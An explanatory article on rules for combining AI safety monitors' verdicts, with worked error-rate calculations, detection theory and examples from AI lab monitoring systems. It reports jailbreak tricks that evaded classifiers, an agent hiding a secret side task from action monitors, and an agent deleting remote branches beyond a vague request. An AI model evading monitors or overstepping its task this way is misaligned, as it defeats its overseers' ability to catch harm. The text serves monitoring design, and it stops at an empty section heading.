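# Any-flag versus all-agree rules for combining several AI safety monitors

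## What monitors do and how their verdicts are combined

An AI safety monitor is a model or classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and judges whether they are harmful. Developers run monitors on chatbots, for instance to stop them from explaining how to make a weapon, and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. A flag is one monitor's verdict that an item is harmful. An alert is the whole monitoring system's decision to block the item, pause, or send the item to a person.

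A system with a single monitor raises an alert whenever that monitor flags. When there are several monitors, the system needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. Under the any-flag rule, it raises an alert if at least one monitor flags. Under the all-agree rule, it raises an alert only if every monitor flags. The choice of rule matters because monitors often disagree, partly because they read different inputs.

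### What a monitor reads

The obvious way to monitor a chatbot is to run one classifier on the user's prompt and another on the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, moved away from this arrangement. Some attackers told the model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so the output seemed to be about food when read without the prompt. Others split a forbidden question into pieces and scattered them through a computer program, so the prompt looked harmless until the model put the pieces together. The replacement monitor reads the output alongside the prompt, checking the output in batches of tokens (word fragments) while the model is still writing.

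Agents give monitors more to read, especially their tool calls (the commands they run, the pages they fetch and the files they change). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's commands in place of the user. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, because the agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and tool results, because a file or web page may contain instructions that an attacker planted. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, typically also sees tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning.

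That reasoning, the chain of thought, is the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer or act. It can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) give three conditions for a monitor to be able to use it: the model must need the written steps, the text must be in readable human language, and it must match the computation that produced the answer. None of these conditions is guaranteed. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

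A monitor can also read a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token, instead of its text. Such a monitor is usually a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals.

### From a score to a flag

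Most classifiers produce a score and raise a flag when the score passes a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues built a probe that computes a weighted sum, *z*, for each token. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts *z* into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, so *z* = 0 gives an estimate of 50%. The probe then averages *z* over recent tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag, and compares the average with the threshold.

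Developers choose the threshold. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues based it on how many refusals they would accept, setting it so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A developer more worried about misses can set the threshold lower. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safety classifiers that the company set to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and widened it for Claude Fable 5 because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

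Some monitors answer yes or no instead of giving a score. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a task and another model's solution, and asks whether the solution contains misbehavior. The wording of the instruction affects how readily such a monitor flags, much as a threshold would. The first filter in Anthropic's auto mode also answers yes or no, and its instruction to "err on the side of blocking" has much the same effect as a low threshold.

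### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 40 of the harmful ones along with 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Five quantities describe the situation:

- The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful: 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The miss rate is one minus recall: 10 of 50, or 20%. Anthropic and others call it the false-negative rate.
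- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags: 199 of 9,950, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are about truly harmful items: 40 of 239, or about 17%.

The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to mix up. This monitor is wrong about only one harmless action in fifty, but five of its six alerts are false because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 200 to one. Unlike recall and the false-alarm rate, precision depends on the base rate. Yang and colleagues' benchmark pairs every piece of misbehavior with a benign counterpart, so its base rate is 50%. A monitor with the same 80% recall and 2% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 98% on that benchmark, which would greatly overstate its precision on live traffic.

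A monitor's measured rates also depend on which actions are counted. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission, and the reviewer never saw them. It reviewed the other 720 and denied 7, which is about 1% of the actions it reviewed and 0.07% of all actions. Similarly, a monitor may catch nearly all the harmful actions it reviews but miss others because it never sees them, so its recall over all actions may be lower.

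One also has to define an item, which might be a single command, a reply, or a whole session. A monitor that checks a reply batch by batch has many chances to flag it, and a single flag cuts the reply off. Even one monitor of this kind therefore applies an any-flag rule to its own successive verdicts.

### One action, two monitors

Anthropic keeps a log of occasions when its agents overstepped. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work on software, and copies may exist both on the user's machine and on a remote server. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched a group of them, and issued a command to delete them.

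A monitor that reads the request and the command has good grounds to flag the deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. Suppose the agent reasons that the user wants old branches gone, that these look old, and that deleting them will finish the job. A second monitor that checks only this reasoning for signs of bad intent finds none and clears the deletion. According to Anthropic, overeager behavior is hard to catch because the agent is trying to help.

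The monitors can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports cases in which an agent openly mentioned a secret side task in its reasoning, but its tool calls contained no evidence of it. In such cases, the reasoning monitor would flag the agent and the action monitor would clear it.

Back to the branches, with one flag and one clearance. The any-flag rule stops the deletion, and the all-agree rule lets it run.

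Any-flag and all-agree are both special cases of a k-of-n rule, which raises an alert if at least k of the n monitors flag. Any-flag is k = 1, and all-agree is k = n. If we add a third monitor, such as a probe on the agent's activations, and it also clears the deletion command, a 2-of-3 rule lets the command run because only one monitor has flagged it.

Counting votes discards how high each monitor's score was. A weighted score keeps that information by multiplying each monitor's score by a weight, adding the results, and applying one threshold to the sum. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic gives a weight of 0.55 to a probe and 0.45 to a separate classifier, and adds their scores on the *z* scale described above. Suppose the same weights are used in the branches example, where the action monitor gives *z* = 2 (an 88% probability of harm) and the reasoning monitor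 gives *z* = −1 (27%). The sum is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.65, so the system stops the deletion if the threshold is 0 but allows it if the threshold is 1.

In a two-stage check, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything, and a more careful one checks only what the first flagged. If the second verdict is final, an alert needs a flag from both, as under the all-agree rule, but the second monitor has far less to read. The branches would be lost in either order, because the reasoning monitor would overrule the action monitor's flag if it ran second and would prevent the action monitor from running at all if it ran first. The second verdict is not always final. Cunningham and colleagues use their weighted sum at the second stage, so a strong score from the probe still counts after the classifier has given its own.

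### Alerting and approving

People describe these rules in terms of either alerts or approvals, and the meaning of "unanimous" depends on which they use. A unanimous alert requires every monitor to flag an action, whereas a single objection is enough to prevent unanimous approval. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents uses alerts. Developers attach checks called guardrails, and the run halts as soon as one of them trips. The Codex reviewer instead approves or denies actions, and an action that crosses the sandbox boundary waits for its approval.

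Suppose a company adds a second reviewer and announces that approval must be unanimous. Either reviewer can now stop an action alone, which is the any-flag rule, the stricter of the two. Had the company announced that alerts must be unanimous, it would have adopted the all-agree rule, and either reviewer could let an action through alone. Logicians know the equivalence as one of De Morgan's laws: "not all clear" means the same as "at least one flags". For any k, a rule that raises an alert at k flags out of n is a rule that approves when at least n − k + 1 monitors clear. With three monitors it works out like this:

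| Stated as a rule for alerting | The same rule, stated for approving | If one monitor flags and two clear |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if at least one flags (any-flag) | Approve only if all three clear | Stopped |
| Alert if at least two flag (2-of-3) | Approve if at least two clear | Runs |
| Alert only if all three flag (all-agree) | Approve if at least one clears | Runs |

"Stop if any monitor flags" and "run only if all monitors approve" are equivalent only when every monitor returns a verdict. If a monitor times out or returns something the system cannot parse, the first rule still lets the action run unless another monitor flags it, while the second blocks it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code follows the second approach and denies an action when its server-side check gives no verdict.

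### What an alert sets off

What a false alarm costs depends on what the system does next. Developers have a range of responses:

- Block and retry. Codex and Claude Code refuse the action, give the agent a reason, and tell it to look for a safer way. Of the seven denials in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, four ended with the agent finding one and three with the agent stopping to ask the user.
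- Warn. A probe in Claude Code scans the web pages and files that the agent is about to read, and where it suspects planted instructions it adds a warning to the agent's context.
- Hand the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that a request blocked on Claude Fable 5 goes by default to a less capable Claude model, which may answer it. Since the checks cover files, search results and stored memory, text the user never typed can cause the switch.
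- Pause. A user who has turned automatic switching off gets a halted conversation instead, and can edit the message and try again.
- Ask a person. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews.
- Ban the account. An OpenAI statement, reposted as The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, lists disabling an account, banning the same user's other accounts, and working to stop the user from opening new ones.

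If an agent is blocked by mistake, it may need one extra attempt, which the user might not notice. A mistaken pause interrupts someone's work, human review takes up a reviewer's time and attention, and a mistaken ban shuts a person out of the service. A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for blocks could be indefensible for bans. A developer can also use different rules for different responses, such as making an agent try again after a single flag but banning a user only when several monitors agree.

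## How each rule changes missed harms and false alarms

Under the any-flag rule, each added monitor can catch harmful items the others missed, but it also adds false alarms. Under the all-agree rule, an added monitor can remove false alarms but can also let harmful items through. The size of these effects depends on how accurate the monitors are, where their thresholds are set, and how often they make the same mistakes.

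### Three monitors with fixed thresholds

The calculation is simplest when the monitors' errors are independent. This means that when one monitor misses a harmful item, the chance that another misses it doesn't change, and the same holds for false alarms on harmless items. Real monitors often make the same mistakes, which can change the results a great deal.

Let each of *n* monitors have recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*. The any-flag rule misses a harmful item only if all *n* monitors miss it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so its recall is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, its false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The all-agree rule has recall *r*ⁿ and false-alarm rate *f*ⁿ. For a k-of-n rule, one adds up the probabilities of exactly *k* flags, *k* + 1 flags, and so on up to *n*. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor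 Systems*, write this as a binomial sum:

recall = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *r*ʲ × (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for *j* from *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* monitors out of *n*. Replacing *r* with *f* gives the false-alarm rate. For the 2-of-3 rule, recall is 3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³.

Suppose three monitors each have 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, and they check a million actions, of which 100 are harmful.

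| Rule | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| Any-flag | 99 | 58,802 | 0.17% |
| 2-of-3 | 90 | 1,184 | 7% |
| All-agree | 51 | 8 | 86% |

Compared with a single monitor, the any-flag rule catches 19 more harmful actions but raises about 38,800 more false alarms, or roughly 2,000 for each extra catch. A reviewer would have to read nearly 600 alerts to find one harmful action. Under the all-agree rule, about six in seven alerts are correct, but almost half of the harmful actions are missed. The 2-of-3 rule catches ten more harmful actions than a single monitor, with about a seventeenth of the false alarms. This is because two monitors with 80% recall often catch the same harmful action, but they seldom both flag a harmless one when each has only a 2% chance of flagging it.

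Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, say that in large groups, the share of votes needed for a positive decision should lie between the individual false-alarm rate and the individual recall. In the example, about 80% of the monitors flag a harmful action and about 2% flag a harmless one. Any cutoff between those two shares separates harmful from harmless actions more reliably as the group grows. The all-agree rule's cutoff is always 100%, which is too high. The any-flag rule's cutoff is 1/*n* for *n* monitors, which is too low once there are more than 50 monitors because it falls below 2%.

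Consider ten monitors that each catch 80% of harmful actions and flag 2% of harmless ones. The any-flag rule flags 18% of harmless actions, and the all-agree rule catches only 11% of harmful ones. A rule that requires at least four flags would catch 99.9% of harmful actions, with about 30 false alarms per million harmless ones. That result is too good to expect in practice because it depends on the monitors making errors independently.

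A simple majority rule can also fail. If each monitor catches only 30% of harmful actions, a large panel will hardly ever reach a majority on one, but a rule that requires only 15% of the monitors to flag an action would work well.

Thomopoulos and colleagues proved that if two identical monitors have fixed thresholds, no rule based on their votes can raise recall above one monitor's without also raising the false-alarm rate. To keep that rate at exactly 2%, a system would have to raise an alert whenever both monitors flag and in a random half of the cases where they disagree. Its recall would then be 80%, the same as for one monitor. With three monitors, a system that raises an alert on two or more flags, and on about a third of single flags chosen at random, keeps the false-alarm rate at 2% and raises recall to 93%.

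### Resetting the thresholds

Comparing the rules at fixed thresholds is incomplete, because developers can change the thresholds when they change the rule. A developer whose all-agree system raises eight false alarms per million actions has room to make each monitor much more sensitive, while one whose any-flag system raises 58,800 will probably make each monitor less sensitive. It is fairer to adjust the thresholds until both rules produce the same rate of one kind of error, then compare their rates of the other.

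In this example, two independent monitors each give every item a score. Scores for harmless items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful items follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The combined system is allowed to flag 1% of harmless items.

- One monitor alone needs a threshold of 2.33, which 1% of harmless scores exceed. It catches 37% of harmful items.
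- Under the any-flag rule, each monitor may flag only about 0.5% of harmless items, because the two sets of false alarms add up. The thresholds rise to 2.57. Each monitor catches 28% of harmful items, and together they catch 1 − 0.72² = 49%.
- Under the all-agree rule, each monitor may flag 10% of harmless items, because 10% of 10% is 1%. The thresholds drop to 1.28. Each monitor catches 76% of harmful items, and both catch 0.76² = 58%.
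- If the system adds the two scores, the harmful and harmless sums have means 4 apart and a standard deviation of √2. The gap is therefore 2.83 standard deviations instead of 2. A threshold of 3.29 on the sum catches 69%.

The all-agree rule now catches more than the any-flag rule, the reverse of the first example. For example, an item that scores 1.7 with both monitors exceeds both all-agree thresholds, and the sum of its scores is high enough for an alert, but neither score is high enough for the any-flag rule. An item that scores 3 with one monitor and 0 with the other triggers only the any-flag rule.

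The item with two middling scores is the more suspicious one. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more often a piece of evidence occurs among harmful items than among harmless ones. It is about 16 for scores of 1.7 and 1.7, and about 7 for scores of 3 and 0. With these distributions, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 4, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the scores, so it depends only on their sum. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible recall at any given false-alarm rate, so no other way of combining these two scores can do better than adding them and setting a threshold on the sum.

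The order of the two voting rules depends on which error the developer holds down:

| Rule | Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate | Recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 37% | 14% | 63% |
| Any-flag | 49% | 19% | 42% |
| All-agree | 58% | 31% | 51% |
| Sum of scores | 69% | 40% | 31% |

All-agree works better than any-flag when false alarms have to be rare, and any-flag works better when misses have to be rare. In this example, the two rules perform equally well at a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Cunningham and colleagues allowed their classifiers a far lower rate, 0.1%, in most tests.

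Adding the scores gives the best result in every column because voting discards information. Thomopoulos and colleagues give an example with four sensors, each with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Requiring at least two of the four to vote yes gives 99.95% recall and a 1.4% false-alarm rate. Adding the sensors' raw readings gives 99.98% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

### Monitors that look for different harms

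The second example assumes that both monitors respond to every harmful item. Suppose instead that half of the harmful items are requests for weapons, which only one monitor recognizes, and half are malicious code, which only the other recognizes. Each monitor flags the kind of harm it doesn't recognize no more often than it flags harmless items.

If two monitors each catch 80% of a different kind of harm and flag 2% of everything else, and their errors are independent, the any-flag rule catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.98 = 80.4% of harmful items. The all-agree rule catches 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6%, because the monitor that doesn't cover a given harm flags it only by accident.

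Lowering the thresholds helps the all-agree rule only a little. With the same normal distributions as before and a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, recall is 29% for any-flag, 19% for one monitor alone, 18% for the sum of scores and 8% for all-agree. Summing the scores now does slightly worse than using one monitor because the blind monitor adds only noise.

The gap widens as the specialist monitors improve. If the harmful and harmless means are 4 standard deviations apart, the any-flag rule catches 92% of harmful items and summing the scores catches 69%. The all-agree rule stays at 10% because, with equal thresholds, the monitor that is blind to the harm flags only one item in ten.

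The likelihood ratio explains this result too. When a harmful item may be of either kind, its likelihood ratio is the average of the ratios for the two kinds, and the larger one dominates the average. A single high score is therefore enough to flag the item, which is nearly the any-flag rule. A similar situation arises in radar. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, point out that a signal may reach only some sensors when their coverage areas do not fully overlap.

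The independence formulas also fail for specialist monitors. In the first version of this example, each monitor's recall averages 41% across both kinds of harm. From that figure, the formulas would give 65% recall for any-flag and 17% for all-agree, but the true figures are 80% and 2%. The formulas fail because each specialist probably misses the items that the other catches. A developer therefore needs each monitor's recall for each kind of harm, not just the overall average.

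Many pairs of monitors fall between these extremes. For example, a reasoning monitor and an action monitor catch some, but not all, of the same misbehavior. When several monitors cover each kind of harm, a developer can group them by harm, add the scores within each group, and apply the any-flag rule across the groups.

### Weighing each vote

Engineers developed a general theory of such combinations, called distributed detection, in the 1980s. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) reports that they wanted it for radar spread over several sites, at a time when sending data was expensive. Each site therefore sent a short verdict to a fusion center, which made the final decision. AI monitors that run in the same data center don't have this constraint and can pass on their full scores, but some monitors answer only yes or no.

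The founding paper, *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981), covers two detectors that share a common penalty for errors but decide separately, each from its own measurements. *Sensor Correlation and Data Fusion Theory* (Sandell, 1984) summarizes the result. Each detector should apply a threshold, and the two thresholds come from a pair of equations that must be solved together, so the best threshold for one detector depends on the other's.

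One consequence of this coupling, reported by Viswanathan and Varshney, is that two identical detectors sometimes do best with different thresholds, although using the same threshold usually works almost as well. Another is that the best messages to send to a fusion center may be very poor verdicts on their own, as Tsitsiklis warns in *Decentralized Detection*. In the all-agree system above, for example, a monitor that flags 10% of harmless items would be unusable alone, but two of them together flag only 1%.

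Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, took up a question that Tenney and Sandell had left open. If the detectors and their thresholds are already fixed, how should a fusion center combine their votes? Their answer is to compute the likelihood ratio of the whole set of votes. When errors are independent, this is the product of the ratios for the individual votes, so their logarithms add:

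- A flag from a monitor with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* adds log(*r*/*f*).
- A clearance adds log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*)), which is negative for any useful monitor.

The system raises an alert if the monitors' total score exceeds a threshold that depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is. For a monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, a flag adds log(0.8/0.02), or 3.69 in natural logarithms, and a clearance adds log(0.2/0.98), or −1.59. So a flag from this monitor is much stronger evidence of harm than a clearance is of harmlessness.

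Changing a monitor's vote from a clearance to a flag moves the total by log[*r*(1 − *f*)/(*f*(1 − *r*))]. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) uses this quantity as the monitor's weight, which is larger for more reliable monitors. Suppose the monitor just described works alongside two weaker ones, each with 50% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. Its weight is 5.3, and theirs are 2.2 each. The likelihood ratio is 12 if only the strong monitor flags and 5 if only the two weaker ones do. A 2-of-3 rule would raise an alert only in the second case, even though the evidence of harm is stronger in the first.

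Counting votes is optimal only when the monitors' errors are independent, all monitors have the same recall and the same false-alarm rate, and recall exceeds the false-alarm rate (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*). Under these conditions, the optimal decision depends only on how many monitors flagged, so the best rule is a k-of-n rule, which raises an alarm when at least k of the n monitors flag.

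In other cases a k-of-n rule is a convenient simplification. There are many alternatives, even among rules under which an extra flag never cancels an alert. Viswanathan and Varshney count 168 such rules for four monitors, of which only four are k-of-n rules, and 7,581 for five monitors, of which only five are.

The Chair–Varshney rule also works for trained classifiers. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015) applied it to four classifiers that checked a phone user's identity from writing style, app use, browsing and location.

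### How costs and the base rate set *k*

An alert is worth raising if the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the condition is:

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × share of items that are harmless) / (cost of a miss × share of items that are harmful)

For the three identical monitors of the first example, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

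| Monitors that flag | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the action is harmful | An alert pays if one miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0085 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1.2 million false alarms |
| One | 1.7 | 1 in 6,000 | 6,000 false alarms |
| Two | 327 | 3.2% | 31 false alarms |
| Three | 64,000 | 86% | 0.16 false alarms |

The any-flag rule is therefore the best of the three if a miss is at least 6,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The 2-of-3 rule is best between 31 and 6,000, and all-agree is best below 31. As a check, if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the misses and false alarms over the million actions are together as bad as about 59,600 false alarms under any-flag, 11,600 under 2-of-3 and 48,800 under all-agree.

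The damage from a false alarm depends on what the alert triggers, and includes any time a human reviewer spends on it. For the same monitors, any-flag can therefore be the better rule when an alert only makes an agent try again, and all-agree can be better when an alert closes an account.

The base rate matters just as much. If 1 action in 200 is harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, the boundaries between the rules fall by a factor of 50, from 6,000 and 31 to about 120 and 0.6. A developer who considers one miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should then switch from 2-of-3 to any-flag.

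With two monitors, any-flag and all-agree give different results only when the monitors disagree. *Distributed Detector Systems as a Problem in Optimization with Nonlinear Constraints* (Blankenbecler and Kantor, 1987) shows that a single number, *W*, the right-hand side of the condition above, captures all the relevant costs and base rates. For two identical monitors, any-flag is the better rule if *W* is less than *r*(1 − *r*)/(*f*(1 − *f*)). With 80% recall (*r*) and a 2% false-alarm rate (*f*), that limit is 8.2. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, any-flag is better if a miss is more than about 1,200 times as costly as a false alarm.

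These calculations suggest using a higher *k* when harms are rare and false alarms are serious. Marshall and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that under those conditions a group should usually act on less than a majority. The results differ because their individuals have already adjusted their own thresholds to the base rate and to how bad each kind of error is. These individuals seldom give a positive verdict even when one is correct, so a few positive verdicts are strong evidence. In one of their simulations, a false positive was treated as ten times as bad as a miss. Large groups using majority rule always answered "no", while a quorum of 3.5% brought their accuracy close to 100%.

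The same thing can happen to AI monitors. Suppose a developer, worried about false alarms, raises each monitor's threshold until its recall is 30% and its false-alarm rate is 0.02%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a flag from only one of three such monitors justifies an alert if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who sets strict thresholds and also requires the monitors to agree is correcting for false alarms twice, and will miss harm that the monitors could have caught.

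### What the optimal rule requires

The Chair–Varshney rule needs each monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, the base rate, and weights for how bad each type of error is, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes. A developer who cannot estimate the base rate or the weights can instead use the Neyman–Pearson approach, which maximizes recall while keeping the whole system's false-alarm rate within an acceptable limit. Thomopoulos and colleagues used this approach, which still requires each monitor's error rates. Even for a plain vote count, Abdelkader and colleagues point out that choosing the threshold *k* to meet a false-alarm target requires either statistical information or a validation set.

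False-alarm rates are fairly easy to measure, because nearly all live traffic is harmless. Recall is much harder to measure. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, finding 50 harmful ones by random sampling would mean labeling about half a million actions. Developers can write harmful test cases instead, but a monitor may do better or worse on those than on real ones.

Small samples make the weights uncertain. If a monitor catches 40 of 50 harmful test cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the weight of a flag rises only from 3.5 to 3.8 over that range, while the weight of a clearance doubles in size, from −1.1 to −2.2.

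Very low false-alarm rates are harder to estimate precisely. A monitor that flags 2 of 1,000 harmless test cases could have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.05% to 0.7%. If its recall is 80%, the likelihood ratio of its flag could be from 110 to 1,450.

If a monitor flags none of the harmless test cases, its estimated false-alarm rate is zero and the formula gives its flags infinite weight. That monitor could then trigger an alert whatever the others found. A monitor that catches every harmful test case can likewise block any alert, because the formula treats its failure to flag an item as proof that the item is harmless. Adding a small constant to each count before computing the rates avoids both results.

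Rates can also change after testing. Suppose each monitor in the first example has a false-alarm rate of 5% on live traffic instead of 2%. False alarms rise from 58,800 to 142,600 under the any-flag rule, from 1,184 to about 7,250 under 2-of-3, and from 8 to 125 under all-agree. The increases are roughly 2-fold, 6-fold and 16-fold. The more flags a rule requires, the more it magnifies an error in the estimated false-alarm rate, though all-agree still produces by far the fewest false alarms.

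The best choice of *k* is less sensitive than these counts. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, 2-of-3 is the best of the three rules at either false-alarm rate. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best rule changes from 2-of-3 to all-agree. A rough estimate is therefore often good enough to choose a counting rule, but not to predict how many alerts that rule will raise.

Abdelkader and colleagues note that when some votes do not arrive, the system must adjust its threshold to the number that did. If one of the three monitors times out, a 2-of-3 rule has to become either any-flag or all-agree for the remaining two. With the figures above, a developer who considers one miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should require both monitors to flag, and one who considers it as bad as 2,000 should act on a flag from either.

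Another approach is to choose the cutoff directly from data. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* did this for groups of up to 15 radiologists reading mammograms. For each group, the researchers used half of the mammograms to find the cutoff that best met a given goal, such as catching more cancers at an unchanged false-positive rate. They tested it on the other half and repeated the procedure 2,500 times. The tuned cutoffs did better than one set halfway between the radiologists' average false-positive rate and their average recall.

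With enough labeled data, a developer can estimate how often each pattern of votes occurs among harmful and harmless items, without assuming that the monitors are independent. *Distributed Decision Fusion Using Empirical Estimation* covers correlated detectors this way. But the number of possible patterns doubles with each added monitor. Three monitors can produce 8 patterns and ten can produce 1,024, far more than a few dozen harmful examples can cover.

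Some engineers have tried to judge detectors without labels. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a method that judges each detector by how often it agrees with the combined verdict of all the others. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* extends the approach to cases where the two possible states are not equally common, using the system's own combined verdict as the reference. The weakness for AI monitors is that if they all miss the same harmful action, the method records the action as harmless and counts each monitor's clearance as correct.

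## When monitors make the same mistakes

Monitors often miss the same harmful items and raise the same false alarms, which reduces the main benefit of each rule. A second monitor that repeats the first one's mistakes adds no catches under the any-flag rule and removes no false alarms under the all-agree rule.

### How correlation changes both rules

Suppose two monitors have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both are wrong about the same item:

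P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the rate for independent errors. The second depends on ρ, the correlation between the two monitors' errors. This correlation is 0 for independent errors, 1 if the monitors are wrong about exactly the same items, and negative if they tend to be wrong about different ones. Misses and false alarms need separate calculations, and ρ may differ between them.

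Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of harmful items and flags 5% of harmless ones, with a correlation of ρ = 0.4 between the monitors' errors of each kind. Both monitors then miss the same 10.4% of harmful items (0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16) and flag the same 2.15% of harmless ones (0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0475).

| | Independent errors | ρ = 0.4 | Identical errors (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag recall | 96% | 89.6% | 80% |
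| Any-flag false-alarm rate | 9.75% | 7.85% | 5% |
| All-agree recall | 64% | 70.4% | 80% |
| All-agree false-alarm rate | 0.25% | 2.15% | 5% |

As two monitors' errors become more correlated, each rule loses some of its advantage and some of its disadvantage. The any-flag rule loses recall, but it raises fewer false alarms because more of the monitors' false alarms fall on the same items. The all-agree rule raises more false alarms, but it catches more harm because the monitors' misses overlap, leaving fewer harmful items that at least one monitor clears. At ρ = 1, both rules give the same results as a single monitor.

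The all-agree false-alarm rate rises almost ninefold, while the any-flag miss rate rises 2.6-fold. The increase is proportionally larger for rarer errors. If each monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless items, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed in most of their tests, two independent monitors would both flag one harmless item in a million. At ρ = 0.4, they would both flag about 400 in a million. The all-agree rule would then remove 60% of one monitor's false alarms, instead of the 99.9% that the independence formula predicts.

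Correlation also weakens the evidence from a unanimous verdict. If errors are independent, two flags are 256 times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. At ρ = 0.4, they are only 33 times as common. Adding up the weights of individual votes, as the Chair–Varshney rule does, therefore overstates the evidence from two flags when errors are correlated.

Any-flag and all-agree give different results only when the monitors disagree. If the correlation ρ is the same for misses and false alarms, it doesn't change which rule is better, because a split verdict (one flag and one clearance) remains 3.4 times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. If misses are more strongly correlated than false alarms, the second monitor catches few additional harmful items relative to the false alarms it adds, which favors all-agree. With ρ = 0.6 for misses and 0.2 for false alarms,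 a split verdict is only 1.7 times as common among harmful items. Stronger correlation in false alarms than in misses favors any-flag.

The error rates alone set limits on the overlap:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

Two monitors' errors overlap most when the weaker monitor repeats every mistake the better one makes. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of monitors with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of items, but the overlap could be as high as 5%. Even at that maximum, ρ would be only 0.69, because it can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. A developer should therefore compare ρ with its highest possible value for the pair as well as with 1.

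The specialist monitors in the previous section, one for weapons and one for malicious code, came close to the lower limit. Each missed 59% of all harmful items, so at least 18% had to escape both. The actual share was 19.6%, which gives a ρ of −0.63.

### Where shared errors come from

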